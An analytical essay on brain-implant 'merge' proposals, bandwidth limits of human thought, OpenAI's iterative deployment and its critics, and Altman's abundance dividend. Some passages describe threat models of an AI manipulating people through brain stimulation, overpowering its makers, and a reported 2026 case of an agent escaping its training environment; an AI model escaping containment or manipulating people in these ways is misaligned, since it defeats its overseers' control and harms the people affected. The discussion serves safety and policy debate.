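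Some of this slowness is inherent in the technology. Musk had said in 2017 that his estimate for healthy users depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities. Every recipient needs brain surgery and years of monitoring for harm, while an AI company can give all its customers a better model overnight. Arbaugh understood that by going first he would get the worst implant Neuralink would ever make.

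### Which schedule changed more?

In early 2020, Metaculus forecasts and Neuralink's projections together implied that healthy people would have implants more than twenty years before AGI. By mid-2023, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about three years, and Neuralink had not operated on anyone.

Neuralink's delays explain only a small part of this reversal, so if Musk made a mistake, it was mostly about AI. The date for a first patient slipped by about three years and the date for healthy users by three to five, while the forecast for AGI moved by 24 years. If the company had met every deadline, healthy people would have begun to get implants between 2025 and 2027, about when the 2023 forecasters expected AGI, and a few early customers might have been ready for it.

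Musk's own forecasts also miss the deadline he set in 2019, that the link should exist before superintelligence or not long after it. At xAI's launch he forecast superintelligence in 2028 or 2029, and in 2024 he guessed that futuristic cyborgs would arrive between 2034 and 2039. Merger would then come five to eleven years after superintelligence, which is hard to call "not long after" unless takeoff is very slow.

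Defenders of implants answer that AI itself could speed up their development. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman imagines research moving so fast that true high-bandwidth interfaces arrive a year after some earlier breakthrough. Such progress could make up for many missed deadlines, but merger still wouldn't work as Musk and Altman first presented it. People would have to get through the arrival of superintelligence without implants, then trust a superintelligence to design them. If it deserved that trust, people would no longer need implants for protection. They might still want them for other reasons, as Ilya Sutskever did when he described becoming part AI as a choice for after the danger had passed.

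### Is the connection really the bottleneck?

Musk argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that implants would help by increasing the bandwidth of human communication. A day has 86,400 seconds, and he said nobody communicates that many tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that language models process, in a day. He therefore put a person's average output at under one bit per second. He added that communicating even this much takes effort, because a speaker has to compress an idea into a few syllables and the listener has to reconstruct it, and some of the meaning is lost at both ends.

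Musk thought implants would soon remove the limit on how fast people could express their thoughts. He said Arbaugh had doubled the previous record for controlling a computer by thought with only 10 to 15 percent of his electrodes working. Musk expected devices to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million in about five years. He also thought two people with implants could exchange ideas without putting them into words, which he had described in 2017 as "uncompressed direct conceptual communication".

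Musk's figure of one bit per second is too low, because a word usually carries several bits. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts speech at about 40 bits per second, so somebody who talks for two hours a day averages a little over three. That correction hardly matters beside the trillion bits per second that Musk credited to computers. A bigger problem is that his average includes sleep and silence, so it measures how much people say in a day rather than how fast they can say it. Someone who can manage 40 bits per second but averages three is using less than a tenth of the available capacity, which would be odd if a slow connection were holding them back. Musk could fairly reply that the limit still matters when people have a lot to communicate, even if they are silent for most of the day.

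Musk also conceded to Fridman that having to compress an idea may be good for people, since it forces them to work out what is essential. He thought it "highly probable" that people would become far more verbose with a higher data rate. He compared this to software. His first computer had eight kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. He still preferred the bigger computer, but his comparison suggests that much of the extra bandwidth would carry padding, which weakens his case for implants.

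In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", published in *Neuron* in 2025, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister instead measured human speed by how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can settle each second. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits settle a choice among about a thousand. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains the measure with typing. Choosing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while hitting the same key harder or blinking between two keys does not count. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

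Zheng and Meister found rates of about this size for speaking, reading, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The senses carry information much faster. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats their calculation for a single eye, in which 6 million cones, the cells that detect color, each send about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. People act on roughly one in every hundred million bits that reach them.

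Musk had used the same figure of 10 bits per second in Dubai, but he attributed it to how slowly people type and speak. Zheng and Meister argue that the limit is in the mind, which would make a faster connection much less useful. They suggest, half in jest, that a person typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might communicate about as fast as someone talking on the phone.

Their evidence does not settle the matter. Jiang points out that every measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies, so people could be thinking faster than they can express, which is more or less what Musk believes. Some of the tasks count against this, however. Slow fingers can't explain why people take in digits so slowly when they can write them down afterwards at leisure. Listening also requires no output, yet Musk told Fridman that he usually plays podcasts at one and a half times normal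 speed, or double speed when he is paying attention, and did not claim to follow them at ten times the speed.

Ten bits per second could be enough to support human abilities. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions each second about which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Jiang argues that practiced movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest. Conversation is similar, since a few words can bring to mind much that both speakers already know. An implant in the motor cortex could record the turning of the cube in great detail and still capture only those few decisions.

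A device that reads the brain more finely could also pick up words that a person is reading silently, is only considering, or has decided not to say. Sending them all would be fast, but it would not express what the person meant. Jiang concludes that the user has to select and confirm what is sent, and confirming happens at human speed.

### What an instant link would leave unchanged

In 2023 an experimental speech implant for a woman with ALS reached 62 words a minute. At that rate, dictating a 100,000-word book would take almost 27 hours. Speaking it at a normal pace of 150 words a minute would take just over 11 hours, and reading it at 250 words a minute would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

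An instant link would eliminate the dictation. This would be a big improvement for the woman with ALS, and would make her faster than people who dictate by speaking. But the author must also decide what the book says. If she completes 1,000 good words in an eight-hour day, which is faster than many writers work, the thinking takes 800 hours. Removing 11 hours of dictation from 811 saves 1.4 percent, and removing 27 from 827 saves about 3 percent. No increase in bandwidth can save more than that, because only the thinking would remain.

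The reader gains even less, because even if the text reached her brain in a millisecond, she would still need 6 hours and 40 minutes to understand it, unless the implant could also understand it for her. If she had to supervise an AI system that produced a hundred plans as long as the book every day, reading one day's output would take her 667 hours. She could approve the plans without reading them, but then she would not be in control of the system.

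The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the main point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that healthy people can get most of what an implant offers from a computer outside the body, without the risk of surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and the slow step is making sense of them. Sending more data would therefore do little to speed up thought unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. The blogger niplav notes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that Bostrom's chapter is about whether implants could create a superintelligence, not whether they could make one safe. Bostrom's objection still applies directly to Musk's worry about keeping up, because Musk hoped a faster link would make people more capable.

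The AI researcher Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, applied the same idea to the race with AGI. He was replying to a post that called for humans to enhance themselves, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of AI. He thought the bottleneck was "human thinking speeds, not communication bandwidth". He also doubted that implants could raise adult intelligence much, because many of the differences between people arise while the brain is first developing. Even if enhancement worked, he thought it would let people keep up with AGI for no "more than a few weeks or months", because the AI half of a cyborg would keep improving while the brain stayed the same. Eventually the cyborg would in effect be just an AI system.

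A little algebra shows why the head start would be so short. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) represents AI's ability as *e* to the power *kt*, where *t* is time and *k* is the rate of growth, and treats unaided human ability as constant. If an implant multiplies human ability by *m*, it delays the point at which AI overtakes the person by the natural logarithm of *m*, divided by *k*. Each doubling of human ability therefore adds one AI doubling time to the delay. If AI doubled its ability every six months, an implant that made people twice as capable would keep them ahead for six more months. One that made them ten times as capable would add about 20 months, and even a thousandfold improvement would add only about five years. Nobody can measure ability on a single scale like this, and doubling the computing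 power used in training does not double what a model can do. But the pattern holds for any steady exponential growth, and niplav also concludes, without the algebra, that implants offer a constant advantage while AI keeps improving.

Kitamura's model also addresses the reply that the AI would be part of the person, so its growth would be human growth. Kitamura assumes that the processing that makes a decision someone's own has to happen in that person's brain. The flow of information between brain and machine can't exceed what the brain can handle, so the person's capacity for real consent is limited, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue, which raises the limit but may change who the person is. The conclusion about implants follows almost immediately from the assumption, which Musk would reject. But he would then have to explain why a decision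 made almost entirely by software should still count as the person's.

While AI systems are weaker than people, a human partner improves the team. Later, people become the slow part, and competition would favor companies that removed them, because their systems would be faster. An article in The Conversation raised this objection in 2017, soon after Musk's Dubai speech, saying there might be less reason to keep humans in the loop as the technology improved.

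### Giving an AI access to the brain

Besides disappointing users by doing too little, an implant could harm them by giving an untrustworthy AI access to their brains. Shulman thought that an AI whose intentions were in doubt shouldn't have read and write access, and that an AI trying to help wouldn't need it, because it would understand what people wanted from ordinary speech. The implant therefore adds little to safety in either case.

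niplav explains why direct access might be worse than a persuasive chatbot. People have always lived among others who wanted to manipulate them by talking, and have presumably developed some resistance to it. Nothing in human history has prepared neurons for an opponent that stimulates them directly. If the AI had goals of its own, it would also have a reason to get rid of the human half of the partnership, because that half might interfere.

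A device that only reads brain signals avoids most of this danger. Through it, the AI could learn what the user wanted and a lot about human psychology, but it could not stimulate the brain to change the user's opinions. But such a device would not give Musk his third layer of the mind, because the AI's ideas would still have to come in through the eyes and ears. To feel like part of the person, an implant would also have to stimulate the brain, and that would let an AI take the person over.

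### What implants could still do

The best case for implants is that they could help in more modest ways than by making people a match for a superintelligence. Shulman thought that enhancement could be valuable if it reached many people before AGI and helped them make better early decisions, above all about how to align the first such systems. He also suggested that the leaders of the United States and China might read each other's brains to verify that they were telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. Fear of cheating is a serious obstacle to any such treaty, so this use could matter more than faster communication with computers. It would require a kind of lie detection that does not exist, and both leaders would have to agree to it.

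In niplav's version, implants could let people follow an AI system's reasoning as it happened and object to a bad step before the system acted on it. People could also do the long-term planning, where dangerous goals are most likely to appear, and leave short-term tasks to the machine. These proposals at least describe what merging would involve, which Musk and Altman seldom did. The blogger became somewhat more hopeful about implants but still thought that research into how AI systems work internally was a better use of effort. The blogger also found it worrying that a company had been built on a vision with no clearly described path to success.

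Matt Angle has a commercial reason to defend fast implants, because he writes for Paradromics, which makes them. Yet he concedes that Zheng and Meister's numbers, if right, appear to upend the stories of transcendence through implants, which assume that a slow connection limits people. At the rates they report, a telephone modem from 1959 could carry the entire output of a mind. Angle still defends high data rates because reading a slow signal can require a high-resolution instrument. A license plate holds only a few characters, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it. More electrodes could make an implant more accurate and reliable even if its user never exceeded 50 bits per second.

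Angle also thinks speed is the wrong measure of what people want. Zheng and Meister propose that a paralyzed person could tell a robot in a few words to give her a sip of beer. That would work, but many people would rather lift the glass themselves, just as people who have lost their sight would rather see their children's faces than hear them described. This is a convincing reason to build better implants, but it is about restoring what illness and injury have taken away and doesn't depend on AGI.

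### Did short timelines silence anyone?

In their main essays and interviews about AI from 2019 to 2024, neither Musk nor Altman said that he talked less about merging because of short timelines. That explanation is an inference from the dates, and it fits one of them better than the other.

This explanation fits Musk fairly well, since he sounded less urgent as superintelligence came closer while his implants came no closer to being ready. He had no reason to announce that Neuralink would miss the deadline he had set. But he continued to argue for merging, so slow implants can explain his change of tone at most.

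Slow implants make Altman's case harder to explain. In his 2017 essay, he offered friendship with a chatbot as an alternative to electrodes. Millions of people were talking to ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, so that half of his proposal had arrived early. If slow implants were the problem, he could have dropped the electrodes and kept recommending the friendship. Expecting advanced AI soon can also push people toward merging. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster, and Altman was writing about "the merge" again in 2025, when he said AGI was nearly here.

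The doubts about bandwidth can't easily explain the change either. Bostrom published his in 2014, and Musk recommended the book that summer, two years before he first proposed a neural lace. Talk of merging had already mostly faded when Zheng and Meister's article appeared. These arguments are good reasons to stop expecting implants to keep people level with AI, but Musk began pursuing implants after hearing an early version of them.

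## Why did OpenAI's leaders come to rely on gradual release?

By 2023 Altman was describing a different way for people to get safely through the arrival of superintelligence. OpenAI would release increasingly capable AI systems one at a time, so that its developers and the rest of society could learn from each before the next. The company calls this iterative deployment. It requires no surgery, and a developer can start with whatever model it already has.

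### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Gradual release began with OpenAI's concerns about GPT-2. In February 2019 the company said that people could use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, so it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this decision as an experiment that might be wrong. In May, Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI added a plan for "staged release", in which the company would publish four sizes of the model, smallest first, so that people had time to study each one, discuss what it meant for society and check its effects before the next.

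OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 that November. Researchers at Cornell University had already asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model, and gives the small gain in credibility as a reason to publish. Larger language models had already appeared, so holding GPT-2 back would not have protected people much. OpenAI still kept to its release schedule, to give other developers an example to study.

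In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to a belief that AGI would come as a sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Brundage, who had left the company by then, replied that the staged release was already iterative. The wording of the 2019 plan supports him. But OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before it finished publishing the small ones, so lessons from those could not change how it built the largest.

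In June 2020, with GPT-3, OpenAI stopped handing out copies of its main models. Customers instead used an API, an interface that let them send text over the internet to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology, so it would start with a small group of approved users and widen access over time. The company could cut off an application that turned out to be harmful, which is impossible once people have their own copies. But the first reason it listed was that selling access would help pay for its research. The same policy now let OpenAI both learn from its users and earn money from them, so it is hard to tell how far the company would have gone with either motive alone.

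Brundage, Jan Leike and others described what two years of this had taught them in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). They had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Because earlier propaganda campaigns had used long articles, they limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and they came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. They also caught hundreds of users attempting kinds of misuse they had not focused on, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. And customers much preferred InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, which OpenAI had originally built for alignment research, not as a commercial improvement.

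This is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that planning misses, even though it comes from the company whose policy it justifies. But all of these problems came from people misusing a model or a model misunderstanding them. None involved a model with aims of its own, which was the danger that merging with AI was supposed to remove.

OpenAI used the phrase "iterative deployment" when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) asked users to report problems it did not yet know about and promised to apply the lessons to more capable systems. One of its examples shows how such lessons could improve a model's answers. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

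Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from the launch of ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes reporting that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, hadn't realized it was out. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million monthly users nine weeks after the launch.

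Altman was puzzled by the public reaction to ChatGPT. In January 2023 he told the journalist Connie Loizos that developers had been able to use the underlying model for about ten months, and that the improvement over GPT-3 should have been predictable. *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* records his plan to think harder about why he had misjudged the reaction. His puzzlement is awkward for the policy of gradual release, because it shows that a small improvement in ability can still have a very large effect. OpenAI had been releasing models gradually to developers for two and a half years, but the public was still unprepared when the company put an existing model behind a chat window.

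### The argument for releasing each system

Altman published the full argument for gradual release in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It starts from the premise that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan "in a vacuum". In the footnotes, he gave examples from OpenAI's own record. The company had not expected the size of models to matter as much as it did, and it had once intended to publish everything.

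If nobody can list a system's failures in advance, people have to find them by using it, preferably while it is weak and the damage is small. Each release also gives governments, employers and schools time to adapt and write rules. The developer uses what it learns from each system to build the next. Altman hoped this approach would minimize the number of "one shot to get it right" situations.

His example for Loizos was the trouble ChatGPT was causing in education, where students had begun using it for their assignments. He thought it was better for schools to deal with this now than to be surprised in a few years by what the whole industry would have by then. He told The Atlantic that OpenAI could have kept building in private for five more years and then released "something jaw-dropping". *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* reports that he found the resulting shock "deeply unpleasant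 to imagine".

Gradual release works only if dangerous failures appear in weak systems in some recognizable form, while people can still repair the damage. Each system must also resemble the next closely enough for the lessons to apply, and the developer must be willing to stop when the results are bad. Altman's essay allows for stopping. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race, but he didn't explain how anyone would recognize that point.

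Altman also had reasons to think that AI was turning out to be more manageable than he had feared. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the essay on a forum for alignment researchers, includes a footnote about "gifts" that OpenAI seemed to have received. AGI would apparently need so much computing power that the world would know who was building it. The most promising systems were language models, which learn from what people have written, rather than agents that evolve by competing with one another out of sight. Altman told Loizos that a developer can simply tell a language model which values to follow. He said this worked only a little so far but would get better.

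Sam Altman's remarks in the Loizos interview are the best clue to why he stopped arguing for a merge. He said he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He added that when traditional AI safety thinkers described what AGI would be like, they revealed more about themselves than they meant to. Five years earlier, in "The Merge", he had himself expected AGI to want to dominate. He still thought the stakes were high, and told the same audience that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". But if people can instruct and correct AI, they have less reason to merge with it and more reason to practice instructing and correcting it.

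### Why might sooner be safer?

AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Altman wrote in the essay that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. In the interview, he said he thought the world was heading that way.

Few people who worry about AI would dispute that a slow takeoff is safer, because it gives researchers time to find out by experiment what goes wrong and gives institutions time to react. Altman also prefers an early start, even though a late one would leave more time for alignment research. He argues that a late start would probably not lead to a slow takeoff, because of what researchers call a compute overhang, meaning computing power that AI developers could use but are not using yet.

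If the largest training run in the world uses one percent of the suitable chips, a developer who discovers the value of larger models and has the money can train one with a hundred times the computing power almost at once. If the largest run already uses half of the chips, the next can be only twice as large until factories produce more. Developers who start early stay close to this limit, so their models cannot improve much faster than the supply of chips allows, while those who start late may use up years of better and cheaper chips in a single jump.

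Altman also wrote that short timelines seem "more amenable to coordination". He didn't explain why, but presumably fewer companies and governments can join a race that ends soon, and a small group can agree more easily.

The shortage of AI chips in 2023 was some evidence for the overhang argument. Musk called them "considerably harder to get than drugs", which suggests there was no large unused stock. But the argument is based on the assumption that the supply of chips grows whether or not anyone builds AI. After ChatGPT's success, investors and large companies moved tens of billions of dollars into similar research, and much of the demand for advanced chips came from AI. If AI developers had waited, chipmakers would have had less reason to build so many, and the overhang would have been smaller than Altman's argument suggests.

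Chips are also only one possible source of a jump. Researchers can discover a better way to train models, and AI systems can start doing the research. Altman accepted this in the same essay, writing that OpenAI expected even a transition that began slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". Mistakes would matter most in those stages. An early start might therefore smooth the beginning of the takeoff but leave the dangerous part as abrupt as before, with fewer years to prepare for it.

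### What gradual release kept from merger

Even without electrodes, gradual release resembles merger because people and AI change together in small steps, so neither faces something wholly unfamiliar. In "The Merge", Altman had written that people and AI were already in a phase of "co-evolution". In the 2023 essay, he wrote that a gradual transition allows "society and AI to co-evolve". He was still using the idea in August 2026, when he told an interviewer that "society and the model will evolve together", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports.

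Merging with AI would change individuals, either through surgery or by making a chatbot one of their closest companions, while gradual release mostly changes laws, schools, jobs and habits. A person who never uses the technology can still benefit from rules based on other people's experience with it. This is an advantage of gradual release, because it doesn't force anyone to choose between an operation and being left behind.

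But gradual release leaves the AI a separate system, so OpenAI would still have to do the alignment work that merging was meant to avoid. In his essay, Altman says the company would develop new alignment techniques as models grew stronger, use AI to help people check the output of other AI, and eventually use AI to devise better techniques. Releasing a model can show its makers that they have failed to align it, but it doesn't give them the technique they lack, and by itself it doesn't help people keep up with a system that keeps improving.

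### Would there be a second chance?

Altman sent a draft of the essay to Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence. Soares later published his comments, adding blunter versions because he thought he had been too polite. He thought OpenAI was on track "to get everyone killed", though he liked much of the draft and praised the company's stated caution, its cap on investors' returns, and its promise to assist other developers rather than race them in the final stages of development.

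He disagreed mainly with the idea that releasing weak systems would help with problems that allow only one attempt. He also didn't expect continuous deployment to smooth out the sharp changes he saw coming. OpenAI's choice of how often to publish a model doesn't determine how quickly ability rises from one model to the next. He suspected that the policy was a rationalization for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making AI more capable.

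Soares did not argue the point at length in his comments, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A weak AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals can't achieve them by force. Whatever it does, people can switch it off and train a better one. The first AI able to overpower people would be in a situation no earlier model had faced, so earlier releases would not have tested how it behaves there. If it behaved badly, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

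The period just below that level might also be short. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Soares co-wrote, gives the example of the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. If general ability rose like that, there would be almost no time to release a nearly superhuman system and watch what happened. Go is a favorable case for this argument because a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. Language models have overtaken people at different tasks at different times, which is closer to the blurry transition that Altman predicted.

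Altman could also reply that he promised only to minimize situations that allow only one attempt, and that his critics have no better way to learn. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay was sympathetic to this, despite disagreeing with much of the essay. The commenter wrote that if people are going to die because they can't learn by trial and error, it is not crazy to look for a way to make trial and error possible instead of working everything out from first principles.

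Soares's alternative was for developers to stop making AI more capable and study the models they already had. He thought those models offered many years' worth of alignment work, especially on understanding what happens inside them. Both men wanted to learn from existing systems, but they disagreed about whether to build the next one in the meantime. Altman, who wanted to continue, argued that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models and that progress on safety and capability often came together. InstructGPT supports his argument, since it was both better behaved and more useful. Soares accepted the connection but replied that capability was already far ahead of safety, and a single example from 2022 doesn't show that safety will catch up.

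### Release and the race

Critics also charged that OpenAI's model releases made everyone else move faster. This objection has more direct evidence than the others. The same forum commenter thought that ChatGPT had "massively" sped up the race, and the rush of investment after the launch supports this. The commenter accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but only if the companies were seriously trying to coordinate. A release that shortened timelines and also made rivals less willing to wait would leave both less time and less chance of coordination.

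One company's gradual release can lead another to rush its own, as Google's position at the time shows. Loizos told Altman that Google had reportedly informed its employees that its own system was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. Altman answered that he hoped people would hold Google to that comment when it launched something anyway. He evidently expected Google to launch, and ChatGPT gave it a strong reason to do so.

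Altman had two replies. The first was that competition was good "at least until we get to AGI", because it lowered prices and because several AGIs with different owners would stop anyone from getting too powerful. This is the old argument for spreading power, except that it no longer involves implants. Soares rejected it for the early period because he thought giving everyone access to the first AGIs would be like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. Altman's second reply was that the industry would have had similar systems within a few years whatever OpenAI did. That is plausible, since the main methods were public. But critics wanted to use those few years for safety research, and Altman himself wrote that an unsafe race would be a reason to change course.

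Others doubted that OpenAI would change course when the time came. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI's essay to an imagined statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise would be welcome, but it wouldn't change what the company does today.

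In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped write OpenAI's 2022 account of its lessons, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him and contrasts his complaint with the company's belief that putting AI into many people's hands would expose its flaws quickly. Altman and Brockman replied, in a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" could help to show the way. Their reply restates the case for learning by experience but doesn't answer Leike's complaint about how much attention the company paid to what it learned.

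### What 2025 and 2026 showed

OpenAI gradually became more open to slowing down. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow development as AI gets closer to improving itself. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an international organization that could coordinate such a slowdown. It also says that AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a shift that Altman had expected to make the final stages of takeoff quick.

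The pace of improvement already seems to have changed. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the errors. Until early 2026 the error measure fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. These figures measure code prediction rather than general ability, and they show faster improvement, not a sudden jump. But gradual release depends on people and institutions learning at least as fast as the models improve, and there are no reports that lawmaking has sped up by a similar amount.

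A clean safety record would not settle the matter either. If a developer's models have done no serious harm only because they are too weak to do it, that record is little evidence that a stronger successor would be safe.

Some events of 2026 support Altman's side. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company stopped after a failure that was not yet catastrophic, much as the 2023 essay had said it would. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found that another incident involving OpenAI, earlier that year, had made the debate at an annual gathering of AI executives, officials and safety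 groups noticeably more urgent.

However, the agent got out during training, before any customer had used it. Iterative deployment was meant to introduce AI to the public in small steps, so it offers much less protection against a model that is dangerous before release.

### A limit on the gap between AI and people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The proposed limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

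This builds on the 2023 essay, which had suggested that leading developers might need to slow down together at critical moments and limit the growth of computing power for new models. The new element is a rule for when to stop, which Soares had found missing. OpenAI also argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, in effect accepting that individual companies cannot control a race through their own releases.

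Other developers were moving in a similar direction. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI the same day. He had delayed the first stage of training for his company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

The proposal also reverses an assumption behind merging with AI. In 2017 Altman wrote that progress toward superhuman AI probably could not be stopped, so people needed to merge with it. He and Brockman now wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control to it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Musk had wanted to close the gap between people and AI by enhancing people, while the proposed limits would keep it small by restricting AI. The limits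 still leave room for people to improve, and the proposal's reference to growing human abilities could cover better tools or education as easily as implants.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They suggested measuring AI by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that nearly all of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict.

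Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another, but a limit relative to people also requires a human score. OpenAI's 2019 results for GPT-2 gave perplexity on four collections of text and listed the human score as unknown for three. Altman and Brockman avoided this problem for the first threshold, which would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

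## Why did the promise of abundance take the place of merger?

Gradual release is a way of reaching superintelligence safely, but it isn't a reason to want it. Altman hardly tried to give a reason in "The Merge", because he thought nobody could stop the technology anyway. From 2021 he offered the abundance argument, that AI will make intelligence and goods so cheap that everyone can be much better off.

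TechSpot reports that in 2016 Altman began to see what AI could do to jobs, and that he ran an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. That same year he told *The New Yorker* that any future without a merge would end in conflict. He later wrote much more about lost wages than about conflict with machines. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* reports that everywhere on his 2023 tour he heard the fear that superhuman AI might mean extreme riches for a few and breadlines for the rest. A yearly payment might calm that fear more than a brain implant would.

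### A dividend for every American adult

Altman (2021) begins "Moore's Law for Everything" by warning that as software does more of the work, power will shift from labor to capital, and that most people will end up worse off than they are now unless policy changes. The title refers to computer chips becoming twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. He thinks this is possible because labor accounts for much of the cost of most things. If robots use solar power to build a house from materials they mine on the site, the house costs little more than renting the robots, which should be cheap if other robots made them.

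Low prices don't help people who have no income, so Altman also proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. The fund would pass both on to every citizen over 18. Altman estimated that this would come to about $13,500 per adult after ten years, and his assumptions give almost the same figure:

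| Step | Companies | Private land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15 percent fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5 percent | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

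The $13,600 each adult would get depends little on AI. Companies double in value in ten years if they grow by about 7 percent a year, which Altman took to be no more than the average of the past century. If nothing grew, each adult would still get $6,800. AI matters much more to what the money would buy. If prices halved every two years, $13,600 would buy after a decade what $435,000 bought at the start.

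Even so, the estimated payment is probably too high. The calculation applies the tax to all $50 trillion of company value, though Altman meant to exempt smaller companies. He also wanted to phase the tax in and charge the full rate only once the economy had grown by 50 percent. Growth of that size had most recently taken 13 years, at about 3.2 percent a year. To reach the full rate in ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 4.1 percent a year. And more than half of the payment would come as shares, which people would have to sell to get cash.

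Land is a harder problem for the argument, since nobody can make more of it. Altman assumed that land would rise in value faster than it had in the past, and in his example of a cheap house, the buyer already owns the plot. Somebody without land could still be unable to afford a home, even if robots could build the house for almost nothing.

The essay shares its main premise with "The Merge". Altman twice calls the AI revolution or its changes "unstoppable", but he now wants people to respond with a tax instead of a merger. He still mentions closeness to machines, forecasting that within a decade computer programs would do assembly-line work and "maybe even become companions". In 2017 he had presented a close friendship with a chatbot as a way for the species to survive, but here companionship is one more job for software.

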